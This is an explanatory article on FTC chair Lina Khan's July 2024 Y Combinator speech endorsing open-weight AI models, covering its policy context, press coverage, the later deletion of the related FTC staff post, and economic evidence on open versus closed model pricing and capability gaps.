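# Lina Khan's July 2024 Y Combinator speech on open-weight AI

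## The setting: open-weight models, the FTC and Y Combinator in July 2024

On 25 July 2024 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told startup founders in San Francisco that AI models whose weights anyone can download could promote competition. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2024) argued that such models could cut founders' costs and free them from depending on the large firms that sell access to AI models and cloud computing.

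Her host was Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies and coaches their founders. Two weeks earlier, on 10 July, FTC staff had published a blog post on the same subject. The speech and the post brought a federal competition enforcer into a dispute within the AI industry over whether developers of powerful models should give them away or only sell access to them, though neither text changed the law.

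### Open and closed models

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers little by little until the model gets good at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The finished weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

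The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file containing the model's weights, so others can download, run and modify the model within the limits of its licence. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file private, and customers use the model through the developer's service or a cloud company's. They usually do this through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets their software send requests and receive answers.

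"Open source" is a more contested label. In ordinary software it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code. An AI model has no exact equivalent, because producing the weights also takes training code and a great deal of data, and a developer can publish the weights while withholding everything else. Many specialists therefore reserve the term for releases that also include the training code, information about the data and a permissive licence. Khan told the founders that the FTC preferred the phrase "open-weights models" because the software definition "does not translate neatly to AI".

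Others used the terms more loosely that summer. Tan (2024) wrote in *Why YC went to DC* that open-source models make "the underlying code" public, though a release of weights alone need not include the training code. Bloomberg Government's *FTC’s Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024) described open-weight models as disclosing what a model "picked up" in training. That is only loosely true, because the weights hold the result of training in a form nobody can simply read, and the training data does not come with them.

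Open weights give a startup more control than an API does. If a company builds its product on an API, the model's owner can raise the price, retire the version the product relies on, or release a competing product. The company's requests also pass through someone else's servers. Khan (2024) said in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*, a speech she gave in Washington that February, that startups had told her they were afraid of feeding sensitive business data to the major AI firms in this way. A company with its own copy of the weights can run the model on its own machines or any cloud provider's, keep its customers' data to itself, and stay with one version for as long as it likes.

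A company that has a model's weights can change the model. FTC staff explained the economics in a June 2023 blog post. The first stage of development, pre-training, gives a "base model" broad competence in language or images and takes enormous computing power. Fine-tuning then adapts the base model to a particular job, with far less data and at far lower cost. One technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, so a developer can do the work on consumer-grade graphics chips. But fine-tuning requires a base model, and a company without one must make a deal with a firm that has one, pay to train its own, or use one that is publicly available.

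Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API. In the week of Khan's speech, OpenAI was offering this free of charge for its small model GPT-4o mini, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. The customised model stays on the developer's servers, however, and the customer cannot take it elsewhere. A startup that uses free open weights instead of an API may still have to rent computing power from one of the big cloud companies. Meta's largest open-weight model of that month had 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each fill about 810 gigabytes, more than ten of the 80-gigabyte chips then common in data centres could hold.

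### What the FTC can do, and what binds

The FTC polices competition and protects consumers, and it describes itself as the only federal agency to do both across broad sectors of the economy. Its competition work targets "unfair methods of competition" and mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Its consumer protection work targets unfair or deceptive practices. According to a memo on its powers (FTC, 2025), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Open-weight models concern the agency on both counts because the same model can help a startup challenge a large firm and help a fraudster clone a voice.

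The legal force of an FTC statement depends on its form. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, they can bring a case before an administrative judge or in federal court. Any resulting order binds the company, which can appeal. A case can have large effects even before it is decided. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, gave up its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the FTC challenged the deal.

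A rule reaches much further because it applies to everyone it covers, but it can also be challenged in court. Khan told the founders in July 2024 that the FTC had banned noncompete clauses, which stop employees from leaving for a rival, and that the ban would free 30 million Americans to change jobs. A Texas district court then struck down the rule nationwide, and the agency's new Republican leadership stopped defending it in September 2025, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump FTC Moves to Stop Defending Worker Noncompete Rule* (2025).

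Staff posts and speeches have no legal force. The FTC describes even the Commission's own guidance documents as advisory, without "the force or effect of law". A staff blog post has less authority than those documents, and a chair's speech commits only the chair, who has one of five votes on the Commission. A company could ignore both of the July 2024 texts without breaking any law. The texts were useful because they showed companies and lawmakers what the agency was watching. In January 2024, Khan had described the FTC's blog posts as "signals that we're sending to the market".

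### Khan on AI before July 2024

Khan, a legal scholar who became chair in 2021, had by then spent a year applying to AI the idea that whoever controls an input everyone needs can decide which companies succeed. FTC staff set out the idea in the June 2023 post, which Reuters' *US antitrust enforcer says generative AI 'raises competition concerns'* (2023) dates to 29 June. The staff named data, skilled workers and computing power as the inputs that a few firms might come to control.

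That post already contained much of the later argument about open models. Staff pointed to image generation, where freely available models had quickly overtaken the proprietary ones that inspired them, and suggested that open models might "open up the playing field" if they could match closed ones in quality. They noted that users had removed the built-in restrictions from open image models and made intimate pictures of people without their consent. They also warned of "open first, closed later" tactics, in which a firm uses openness to attract business and data and then restricts access. The phrase was at least a year old when Khan used a version of it at Y Combinator.

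Her speeches in the following months covered other subjects. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*, delivered at Stanford in November 2023, Khan (2023) argued that antitrust enforcement had helped to create Silicon Valley. A 1956 settlement made AT&T license its existing patents royalty-free, the government's case against IBM led the company to sell hardware and software separately, and the 1998 suit against Microsoft, in her account, cleared the way for Google. She cited an empirical study that found a wave of follow-on inventions by young and small companies after the AT&T settlement. She gave no source for the link between the Microsoft case and Google's rise, and it is much harder to show what would have happened without that suit.

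At the FTC's technology summit on AI on 25 January 2024, Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, described four layers of what people in this debate call the AI stack: applications such as ChatGPT, the models beneath them, the cloud computing the models run on, and the chips inside the cloud (FTC, 2024). The lower layers were more concentrated. Several companies offered models, three dominated the cloud, one led in designing the most advanced chips and another in manufacturing them, and a single firm made the photolithography machines that chip production requires.

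Khan used the summit to announce an inquiry into the ties between cloud companies and AI developers. She relied on Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency compel companies to answer questions even when it isn't preparing a case against them. The FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic about investments that Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft Face FTC Inquiry on AI Partners* (2024) put at more than $19 billion. The inquiry ended in a staff report in January 2025. In a statement on its release, Khan said the report showed how such partnerships can lock companies in and deprive startups of key inputs.

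In March 2024, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, Khan answered an argument that large AI companies and their allies could make against all this: that the United States needs strong "national champions" to stay ahead of its rivals, and so should go easy on these companies. She said that Japan and Europe had protected their champions in the late twentieth century and fallen behind, while the United States had sued IBM and AT&T and got the personal computer. The law firm Mintz, in *FTC Chair Khan* (2024), quotes her as concluding, "We need to choose competition over national champions." She also left open whether antitrust law would be enough for AI, or whether the industry might need the kind of regulation that governments apply to infrastructure.

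Neither Khan's Stanford speech nor her February 2024 speech in Washington mentions open models, but both object to startups' fates depending on the whims of dominant companies. At Stanford she spoke of the "arbitrary whims" of an existing giant, and in February of those of "the existing giants". At Y Combinator she repeated the complaint, this time about the whims of "closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", and presented open weights as part of the remedy.

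### Why Y Combinator invited her

Y Combinator had been asking Washington for that remedy. In June 2024 its president, Garry Tan, said its community included 5,000 startups and 11,000 founders, and that it expected to fund more than 500 new companies that year out of 50,000 applications, almost all of them connected with AI. Few companies at that stage can afford to train a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others build products. Most have to use someone else's, and a good free one saves their investors money.

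Y Combinator's political effort was fairly new. In October 2023 the firm hired Luther Lowe, who had spent years at the review site Yelp attacking Google as a monopoly, to run public policy. Lowe expected to concentrate on access to talent, access to markets and AI, according to Axios' *Y Combinator hires Yelp veteran to lead public policy* (2023). He also admitted that the job was awkward, because venture investors complain about the technology giants but often make their money by selling startups to Google, Meta or Amazon, and an aggressive antitrust enforcer may block such sales. Lowe answered that a founder who wants to sell does better with five possible buyers than with one. Khan similarly said at Stanford that having fewer buyers leads to lower valuations and worse terms.

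She first visited Y Combinator's San Francisco office in the same week as the Stanford speech, for an on-stage conversation with Tan in front of founders and reporters. They discussed startup acquisitions and AI regulation, among other subjects (Y Combinator, *FTC Chair Lina Khan on AI regulation, startup acquisitions, and more*, 2023). In February 2024 the firm co-hosted RemedyFest, the Washington event where she spoke about gatekeepers. The July speech was at least her third appearance with Y Combinator in nine months.

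Tan had gone to Washington that spring to speak for what he called "little tech". He met officials and politicians of both parties and asked them to favour open-source models, to make the largest firms open their systems to competitors' products, and to follow the FTC in banning noncompetes. He said worries about open models reaching bad actors had "so far proven to be overblown" and that closing off AI development would be far more dangerous. Khan shared his enthusiasm for open models but called their misuse "a serious risk" and said it was already doing harm.

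Y Combinator had a financial interest in these policies, which is a reason to check its arguments against other evidence. Some critics also doubted the "little tech" label. In the week of Khan's speech, the investor Roger McNamee attacked its use by Andreessen Horowitz, a much larger venture capital firm, whose startups he called "smallish, but designed to produce global monopolies". Tan continued the campaign after Khan left office, telling a Senate antitrust subcommittee that the concentration of power in big technology companies had severely limited innovation (Tan, 2025, *Testimony of Garry Tan*).

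### The week of the speech

About 200 founders attended the July event. Khan shared the programme with Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, Scott Wiener and Andrew Ng. Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 1047, a state bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, was campaigning against the bill. Kanter's division had discussed open models at a workshop two months earlier. According to the Department of Justice's report, the computer scientist Percy Liang spoke there about the models' importance to researchers and startups, as well as their risks.

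Two days before the speech, Meta released Llama 3.1, including a 405-billion-weight version that it called "the first frontier-level open source AI model". Before then, startups that wanted a model close to the best available generally had to buy access to a closed one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an essay published with the release that open models would also be safer. Meta was thus the leading supplier of the kind of model Khan was recommending to founders. It was also one of the largest technology companies in the world, and her agency was suing it for monopolisation.

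Also on 23 July, Khan and Kanter issued a statement on AI with the heads of the European Union's and the United Kingdom's competition authorities. *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) warned that a few companies might control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that foundation models require, that firms already dominant in digital markets might extend their power into AI, and that partnerships between large firms and newcomers might neutralise rivals. To counter these risks, it set out the principles of fair dealing, interoperability (products from different companies working together) and choice.

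The declaration did not commit anyone to a particular case. The four officials who signed it stressed that their legal powers differed and that their decisions would remain independent. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2024) added that signing it did not alter its reviews of Microsoft's and Amazon's AI partnerships. The declaration does not mention open models, so Khan went beyond what her European counterparts had signed when she recommended such models to the founders two days later.

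## What the FTC staff post and Khan's speech said, and what became of them

### The staff post of 10 July 2024

Staff in the FTC's Office of Technology, which Khan set up in 2023 to bring technical specialists into the agency, titled their post *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*. Khan also preferred the term "open-weights" to "open source". Anyone can check whether a model's weights are available by looking for the file, but Khan told the founders that people across the industry were still trying to agree on what openness in AI meant.

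The FTC has since taken the post down, but several readers quoted it that summer. *Comments of Andy Jung* (Jung, 2024), written for the Washington think tank TechFreedom, quoted the staff as crediting open weights with more innovation, more competition, wider consumer choice and lower costs. The staff also said that some open-weight models can run on a consumer's own device, which can improve "privacy, security, and auditability", a benefit Khan left out of her speech. When a model runs on a phone or laptop, the user's words do not have to go to a company's server, and a researcher can test the same copy as often as necessary.

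The staff conceded that the "lowered costs and barriers" that help startups also help criminals, and warned of "spam, scams, and other harmful uses". Jung thought the FTC's existing powers over deceptive and unfair practices could deal with these harms, and preferred them to new state laws such as SB 1047.

The staff cited the history of open-source software as evidence of the benefits, saying it offered "a vision of the value" that open weights might bring. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's adviser on communications policy, quoted that sentence in a report on open-weight models published days after Khan spoke. But in the report's chapter *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, the sentence follows a warning that large technology companies had learned to use open source to entrench themselves by setting the standards and benefiting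 from other people's unpaid work.

NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the publication of weights "at this time" and instead watch for evidence of specific risks. The AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM and Meta helped found, welcomed the advice and said it agreed with the FTC post, which concluded that open-weight models could "generally benefit the public". Both companies publish open-weight models.

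### Khan's argument at Y Combinator

Khan began by saying that during technological upheaval, a newcomer with a good idea can change an industry, but established companies have the most to lose and may abuse their power to keep their place. They can exploit bottlenecks, meaning inputs or channels that everyone else needs, to decide which newcomers succeed. She thought AI might be such an upheaval, and she recommended openness as a way to keep the outcome uncertain.

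Khan cited Linux as a precedent, an operating system whose code anyone may read, change and share. Programmers had been improving it for more than thirty years, and it now ran systems as different as the New York Stock Exchange and the particle accelerators at CERN. She said some of Y Combinator's most successful companies might never have existed without open-source software, because proprietary software would have cost them too much at the start.

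The comparison with Linux works well for cost but less well for improvement. Linux improves because programmers send their corrections back, so that later users get them too. A startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model usually ends up with its own version. NTIA, quoting academic researchers, noted that developers of open models generally do not see the user feedback and conversation records that closed developers use to improve their products. Heavy customisation also splits users among many variants, which weakens economies of scale.

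Khan then said founders could not simply build their own foundation models, because engineers, computing power and data were expensive and the largest technology companies already had them. "If you control the raw materials, you can control the market," she said. That would shut out smaller companies and leave customers with fewer products from fewer firms.

Open weights would let a startup skip training a model, the most expensive stage, and spend its money on a product instead. Its investors could back new uses of AI without first paying for another model. The startup would also be less exposed to sudden increases in API prices.

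Khan's claims were mostly cautious. She said that open-weight models had "the potential" to promote competition and that developers who used them were "less likely" to suffer a sudden change. She was bolder about how far the benefits would spread, seeing "tremendous potential" for competition "across the AI stack". But the steps she described concern companies that build products on models, and she did not explain how a free model would bring new competitors into chipmaking or cloud computing. NTIA doubted that open weights would substantially change even the market for the most advanced models.

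### Her warnings and her other remedies

Khan told the founders to look at who owned an open model, because the owner might later close it. Her staff had warned of this "open-first, closed-later" strategy in 2023, and she now explained why it works. Each new group of developers and users makes the system more attractive to the next, and data from their use helps the company improve it. Once it is hard for customers to leave, the company restricts access. As examples, Khan cited the FTC's lawsuit against Meta, over its treatment of outside developers who built apps for Facebook, and the Justice Department's cases against Google.

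None of these cases involved an AI model. Meta could cut off an app at any time because Facebook ran on Meta's servers. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back from companies that have downloaded them, but it can withhold the next version. That could still seriously harm a startup, because models go out of date quickly. The data part of the strategy applies less well to open-weight models, since a developer does not automatically learn how other people use a model on their own machines.

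Khan also warned that a developer could publish its weights under a licence that stopped other companies from using them "to meaningfully compete", for instance by forbidding anyone to build a rival product with them. A founder who checked only that the weights were available might discover the restriction after building a company on them. She gave no example of such a licence, and she mentioned Meta only as a defendant, although it had released Llama 3.1 two days earlier.

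Last, she warned that people could use open models to commit crimes, by cloning a voice to defraud someone who trusted it or by making sexually explicit images of people, including children, without their consent. "This isn't speculation," she said. She did not say how much of this abuse depended on open models in particular, or how the FTC would stop it while encouraging their release.

Khan called openness "just one way" to help startups and spent much of her remaining time on others. She had heard from companies that raised money and entered a market, then found that the dominant firms had tied up the engineers they needed. She offered the FTC's ban on noncompete clauses as a remedy, but a Texas court later struck it down. She also recalled the agency's lawsuit against Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, which would have given Nvidia control over designs its competitors relied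 on, and pointed to the FTC's inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. Bloomberg Government reported that the agency was also investigating Microsoft over its relationship with OpenAI and its hiring of staff from the startup Inflection AI, but Khan did not comment on that investigation.

She also said that large companies could not take people's data by quietly changing their terms of service after the fact. She objected on grounds of privacy and also of competition, since a company with millions of existing users can gather far more data this way than a startup can. The FTC could investigate or sue over a merger, a partnership or a deceptive change of terms, but it had no comparable way to make a company publish its weights. Khan could do little more than encourage companies to publish them.

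### What she left out, and how the press reported it

Khan announced no rule, subsidy or enforcement action on open-weight models. She did not mention SB 1047, though its author, Scott Wiener, appeared on the same programme. She also did not discuss whether an open model might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or whether people might lose control of a highly capable system. The harms she did discuss, fraud and sexual imagery, fall much more naturally within a consumer protection agency's work. She did not mention China either, although some critics of open models were warning that companies there could take advantage of American work.

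Much of the coverage simplified the speech. Bloomberg Government reported Khan saying that open models were "more likely to promote competition" and attributed the worry about misuse to unnamed critics, though she had raised it herself and called it a serious risk. The report did not mention her warnings about licences or about developers who later close their models, so her support would have seemed less qualified than it was.

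In *FTC Chair*, a report for Sherwood News the following day, Keegan noted that Khan preferred the term "open weights" but got the reason wrong. He wrote that models labelled "open source" do not make their weights available, but developers often use that label because they have published the weights.

In 2025 WIRED wrote that Khan had "called for a less restrictive approach". This is fair if it refers to developers, since she clearly preferred models that startups could download and adapt, but it would be misleading as an account of what she wanted from government. She did not ask anyone to repeal or relax a rule, and she urged policymakers to be "vigilant" about companies that used openness to gain a dominant position.

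### The removal of the post

By the end of September 2025 the staff post had disappeared from the FTC's website, though the speech stayed online. WIRED reported the removal, and Douglas Farrar, the agency's head of public affairs under Khan, told the magazine it surprised him.

The post was one of many that the FTC removed. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, drawing on WIRED's reporting, recounted in October that the agency had deleted more than 300 posts that March, most of them from Khan's time as chair. In August it removed two more AI posts, both about harm to consumers. WIRED had warned in March that deleting such posts without preserving them could break federal laws on government records and open data. When Gizmodo asked the FTC for comment, it received only an automatic reply about the government shutdown, and Khan's spokesperson declined to comment.

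Gizmodo described the post as an argument that AI models "should be open source". The staff had written instead about open-weight models, and had claimed only that these could bring benefits and also carried risks. But Gizmodo was right to find the deletion odd, because the Trump administration favoured open models. In July 2025 the White House had published its AI Action Plan, which encouraged open models and argued that startups could use them flexibly without depending on a closed provider. Khan had told the founders much the same a year earlier. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models' weights.

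On 18 September, the same month the post disappeared, Gail Slater made a similar case at a conference in New York. At the time she led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, as Jonathan Kanter had when he appeared at Y Combinator with Khan. She said that startups that could build on open foundation models no longer faced "a significant barrier to entry". Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) connected her remarks with the Action Plan. Slater added the conditions that the model be "truly open" and that the developer do it "correctly". These conditions are consistent with Khan's concern about restrictive licences.

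Khan's warning about companies that open first and close later also remained a concern at the FTC after she left. In June 2025 Melissa Holyoak, a Republican commissioner speaking for herself, told an AI conference that enforcers should watch for a strategy called "open early/closed late". Holyoak (2025), in *Antitrust and AI*, traced the idea to testimony that the economist Carl Shapiro gave in 2005. She thought AI was "very clearly" in its open phase. She expected the number of developers to shrink once investors tired of funding unprofitable products, leaving the survivors with less reason to be generous.

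Holyoak used "open" more broadly than Khan did. Her examples included cheap access to a model, free software tools and help with connecting a model to a cloud service, all of which a closed developer can offer and later withdraw. She was also more reluctant to intervene in advance. She said the FTC should act against companies that excluded competitors but should not write rules about what the AI market ought to look like.

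Officials of both parties were also arguing for open weights in 2025, so the removal of the staff post looks more like part of a general clear-out of Khan-era material than a rejection of open weights. The deletion had no legal effect, but it took down the fuller official account of the staff's reasoning, including the passage on privacy that Khan had not repeated.

### Khan on open AI since leaving office

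Khan left the FTC in early 2025, just as the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at far lower cost. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". In *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, a New York Times opinion article, Khan (2025) instead called DeepSeek "the canary in the coal mine". She argued that American technology giants had kept their dominance by buying rivals and building barriers around their businesses, which left them vulnerable to a cheaper foreign competitor. She gave the example of Google, which invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 but made little use of it until some of its researchers left for younger companies.

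In the same article, she wrote that while at the FTC she had argued that developers "should release enough information about their models" for smaller companies to build on them without depending on the dominant firms. This is stronger than what she said at Y Combinator, where she described what open-weight models could do for startups but did not tell any developer to publish one.

R1 would have been a good example for Khan because DeepSeek had published its weights, which any founder could download, but the article does not mention this. She was interested in DeepSeek as a competitor, and she offered little direct evidence that weak competition at home had caused the Americans' trouble. In National Review's *DeepSeek’s Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* (2025), a critic drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if a newcomer could get past the supposedly insurmountable barriers to competition,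 they could not have been as high as Khan believed. DeepSeek's success shows that a new company could produce a strong model, but it is much weaker evidence that a small American startup could do the same, which was the problem Khan had discussed with the founders.

The article also defended "sensible efforts to require adequate testing of models" before companies release them. Khan had not mentioned testing at Y Combinator. It would have complicated her case for open-weight models, because a company can correct or withdraw a closed model after finding a fault but cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

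By the summer of 2026, people in Washington disagreed publicly about open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies, usually fierce competitors, were both warning policymakers about powerful open models. Both sell access to closed models, and Axios pointed out that they stood to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who objected. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington considered a ban that summer and decided against it.

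Khan's own statements that autumn were mainly about companies' responsibility for dangerous systems. In a social media post on 13 September, she wrote that there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". She said law enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives for "creating and releasing dangerous, unvetted, or defective products". Wright (2026) reported in *A Reminder From Lina Khan* that Khan also relied on a 1934 Supreme Court decision, *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, which held that a company could compete unfairly by adopting a harmful practice that its rivals would have to copy or lose business. Khan thought the same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that took dangerous risks knowing that competitors would feel forced to follow.

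Khan repeated the argument in an opinion article whose title was a call to enforce current law against the largest AI companies (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, 2026). On television on 4 October, she said the laws she had in mind included product liability, consumer protection and cybersecurity law (ABC News, *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26*, 2026). Her interviewer said that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI. Khan advised viewers to treat such reports with "a huge grain of salt", because in her view the agency now did what the president wanted.

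Jung had made a similar point about existing law in 2024, but to protect open-weight models from new regulation. Khan's version could also be used against them. If a company is liable for "releasing" a dangerous product, it might be liable for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, even when a stranger removes the safeguards and causes the harm. A developer worried about such a case would have a reason to keep its next model closed.

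Alvaro Bedoya, who had served on the Commission with Khan, addressed open models more directly. On the same day as her September post, he wrote that any attempt by AI companies' leaders to get around antitrust law deserved "deep skepticism", given the economics of their industry and "the threat they face from open models". He suspected that talk of human extinction was helping to justify a cartel. His suspicion rested partly on the view Khan had expressed to the founders in 2024, that free models can take business from companies that sell access to closed ones.

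## Do open weights limit the power of large AI companies?

Khan's argument appealed most to companies that build products on models they did not train, and to those companies' investors. Y Combinator had been making the same case in Washington before she spoke, and was still making it in July 2026, when the White House was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Replit sells software tools based on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, said in an interview for *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) that the Chinese models could "apply some price pressure, which is something we would all welcome".

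Founders also worry about losing access altogether. NTIA noted in 2024 that established companies might cut off API access to startups that threatened them. According to Tunguz, an investor who writes about the AI market, OpenAI cut off the coding tool Cursor in November 2026, after SpaceX bought it, and cited earlier breaches of contract by Elon Musk's companies. Cursor answered that OpenAI handled only about 5% of its traffic. A second closed supplier, Anthropic, protected Cursor in this case by increasing its allocation the same day.

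### How a free model can hold down a price

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Suppose a startup pays an API price of p dollars per million tokens. It could instead run an open-weight model on rented machines for a fixed F dollars a month plus c dollars per million tokens. If it uses q million tokens a month, the API costs pq and hosting costs F + cq. The two are equal when q = F/(p − c), or equivalently when p = c + F/q. Hosting is cheaper if the API price is above c + F/q, so this is roughly the most the API's owner can charge before the customer has a reason to leave.

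In October 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic charged twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At those prices, a startup that used three input tokens for every output token paid an average of $4 per million tokens for OpenAI's model and $8 for Anthropic's.

The fixed cost depends on the size of the open model. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the model would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the chips cost about $51,000 a month. Engineers' time adds $19,000, so F is $70,000. Let c be $1. These costs are assumptions, but they show how much depends on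 scale.

| Tokens used per month | API bill at $8 per million | Cost of hosting | API price at which hosting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $8,000 | $71,000 | $71 |
| 10 billion | $80,000 | $80,000 | $8 |
| 50 billion | $400,000 | $120,000 | $2.40 |

At 1 billion tokens a month, the API price could rise almost ninefold before the startup saved money by hosting the model itself. If the alternative were the cheaper OpenAI model, the startup would need to use about 23 billion tokens a month for hosting to break even. A large customer can credibly threaten to leave after a much smaller price increase. Small customers also benefit from that threat if the API's owner charges everyone the same price, but the owner may instead offer the large customer a private discount.

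Letting someone else host the model is a better option for small companies. A hosting company spreads the fixed cost over many customers and charges each by the token. In May 2026, Alderson wrote in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that dozens of companies did this, generally for less than a tenth of what the leading closed models cost. He compared open models to generic medicines, whose availability lowers prices even for people who never buy them. He thought that if the leading companies raised their prices fivefold, a huge number of customers would switch to open models, especially for undemanding work.

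The newest open models offer a smaller discount. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October at the same price per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, and withheld the weights for the first twelve days. A cheap open model also does not limit the price of tasks it cannot do.

### Chips, clouds and distribution

Some of the strongest criticism came from Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, who had both advised Khan's FTC on AI. In 2023, they and David Gray Widder wrote *Open (For Business)*, a version of which *Nature* later published. The paper found that companies' use of "open" was often closer to marketing than to a technical description. It argued that computing power was "a significant barrier to reusability" even for the most open systems, because running a large model for many users costs a great deal.

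They argue that a startup with free weights still needs chips, cloud computing and a way to reach customers, and that a few large companies control all of these. Cloud providers may even gain from open models. According to NTIA's report, when Microsoft agreed to offer Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, reporters asked why it would support a competitor to OpenAI, in which it had invested heavily. A spokesperson answered that a choice of models would help make Microsoft the go-to cloud for AI work. Civil liberties groups told NTIA that the large cloud providers did not have to carry open models at all, and that they could make rival models more expensive or harder to use than their own.

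NTIA accepted much of this. Training a model is expensive and copying it is cheap, which tends to leave a market with a few large producers who can spend their profits on the next model. Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, when leading universities had hundreds. NTIA warned that open weights alone might create "the perception of more competition" while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled workers. It did expect more competition among products built on models.

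Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, accepts that open models shift profits elsewhere but regards this as normal competition. He points out that Linux copied much of what Windows did, and that value moved to data, distribution and applications. But his examples of what grew out of Linux are Android, which Google controls, and cloud computing, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate. Free software helped many startups, and it also helped some of them become the giants that Khan was later trying to restrain.

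Khan had allowed for part of this criticism by proposing other remedies alongside openness. The sceptics' arguments count most against her hope that open weights would promote competition at every level of the industry, and much less against her narrower claim that open weights would make a startup less dependent on companies that sell access to models.

### What customers chose

The best early evidence on that narrower claim was discouraging. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combined benchmark scores with price and usage records from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many models through one connection. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average, and open models usually caught up with a closed model's scores within three to six months. Yet closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens and more than 95%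 of the revenue.

Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who were using a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. Moving them all would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Across the whole market, they estimated a saving of about $24.8 billion for 2025. This estimate is uncertain because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market and they could not observe everything that matters to customers, such as reliability, trust or the cost of rewriting software. But if customers stayed with closed models despite a saving that large, the closed companies had more freedom to set prices than the break-even calculation suggests.

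The study also left out models that companies fine-tuned or ran on their own machines. Fine-tuning and self-hosting were two of the main uses Khan recommended, so the study probably understates how much open models mattered.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) added data from Microsoft's cloud and found an even wider price gap, with open models 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. They tentatively estimated that a 1% price cut increased use by only slightly more than 1% in the short run.

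Tunguz reported that open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter had risen to 69.1% by mid-2026. Their share of spending may not have risen as much. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, their 31% of tokens would account for about 73% of spending. OpenRouter also attracts developers who find it easy to switch models, so the change there may be larger than elsewhere.

DeepSeek's V3 model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and its R1 model alarmed investors a month later. But SemiAnalysis found that companies made little use of R1 for valuable work. They did use later open models, such as Kimi K3, for that work, and by August 2026 the firm saw these models as a threat to the profit margins of leading AI companies.

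Closed models also lowered prices. In July 2026 Meta undercut its rivals with Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, and Mark Zuckerberg said other laboratories were charging "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* pointed out that Meta, like Google, can subsidize cheap AI with its advertising revenue. A startup benefits from these low prices but depends on a very large company's willingness to keep subsidizing them.

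### How long a lead lasts

The break-even sum assumes that an open model can do the job, so the gap between the best open and closed models matters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that gap in days, using the date on which a publicly available closed model first equalled or beat each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out.

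This method can make the gap look small. It gives Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, a lag of only 71 days, counted from the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But a closed model counts if it beats the open model's score by any margin, and on SemiAnalysis's tests no open model matched GPT-4o until December 2024. Companies may also have stronger models that they have not released. Still, the research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months in 2026, close to Raschka's figures.

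With a gap of three or four months, the leading companies can still charge high prices for whatever only their newest models can do, but they have much less time to do so before a cheaper open-weight substitute appears. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, still pays for the best closed models despite the progress of open ones, because the closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. He sees open models as being in "perpetual catch-up".

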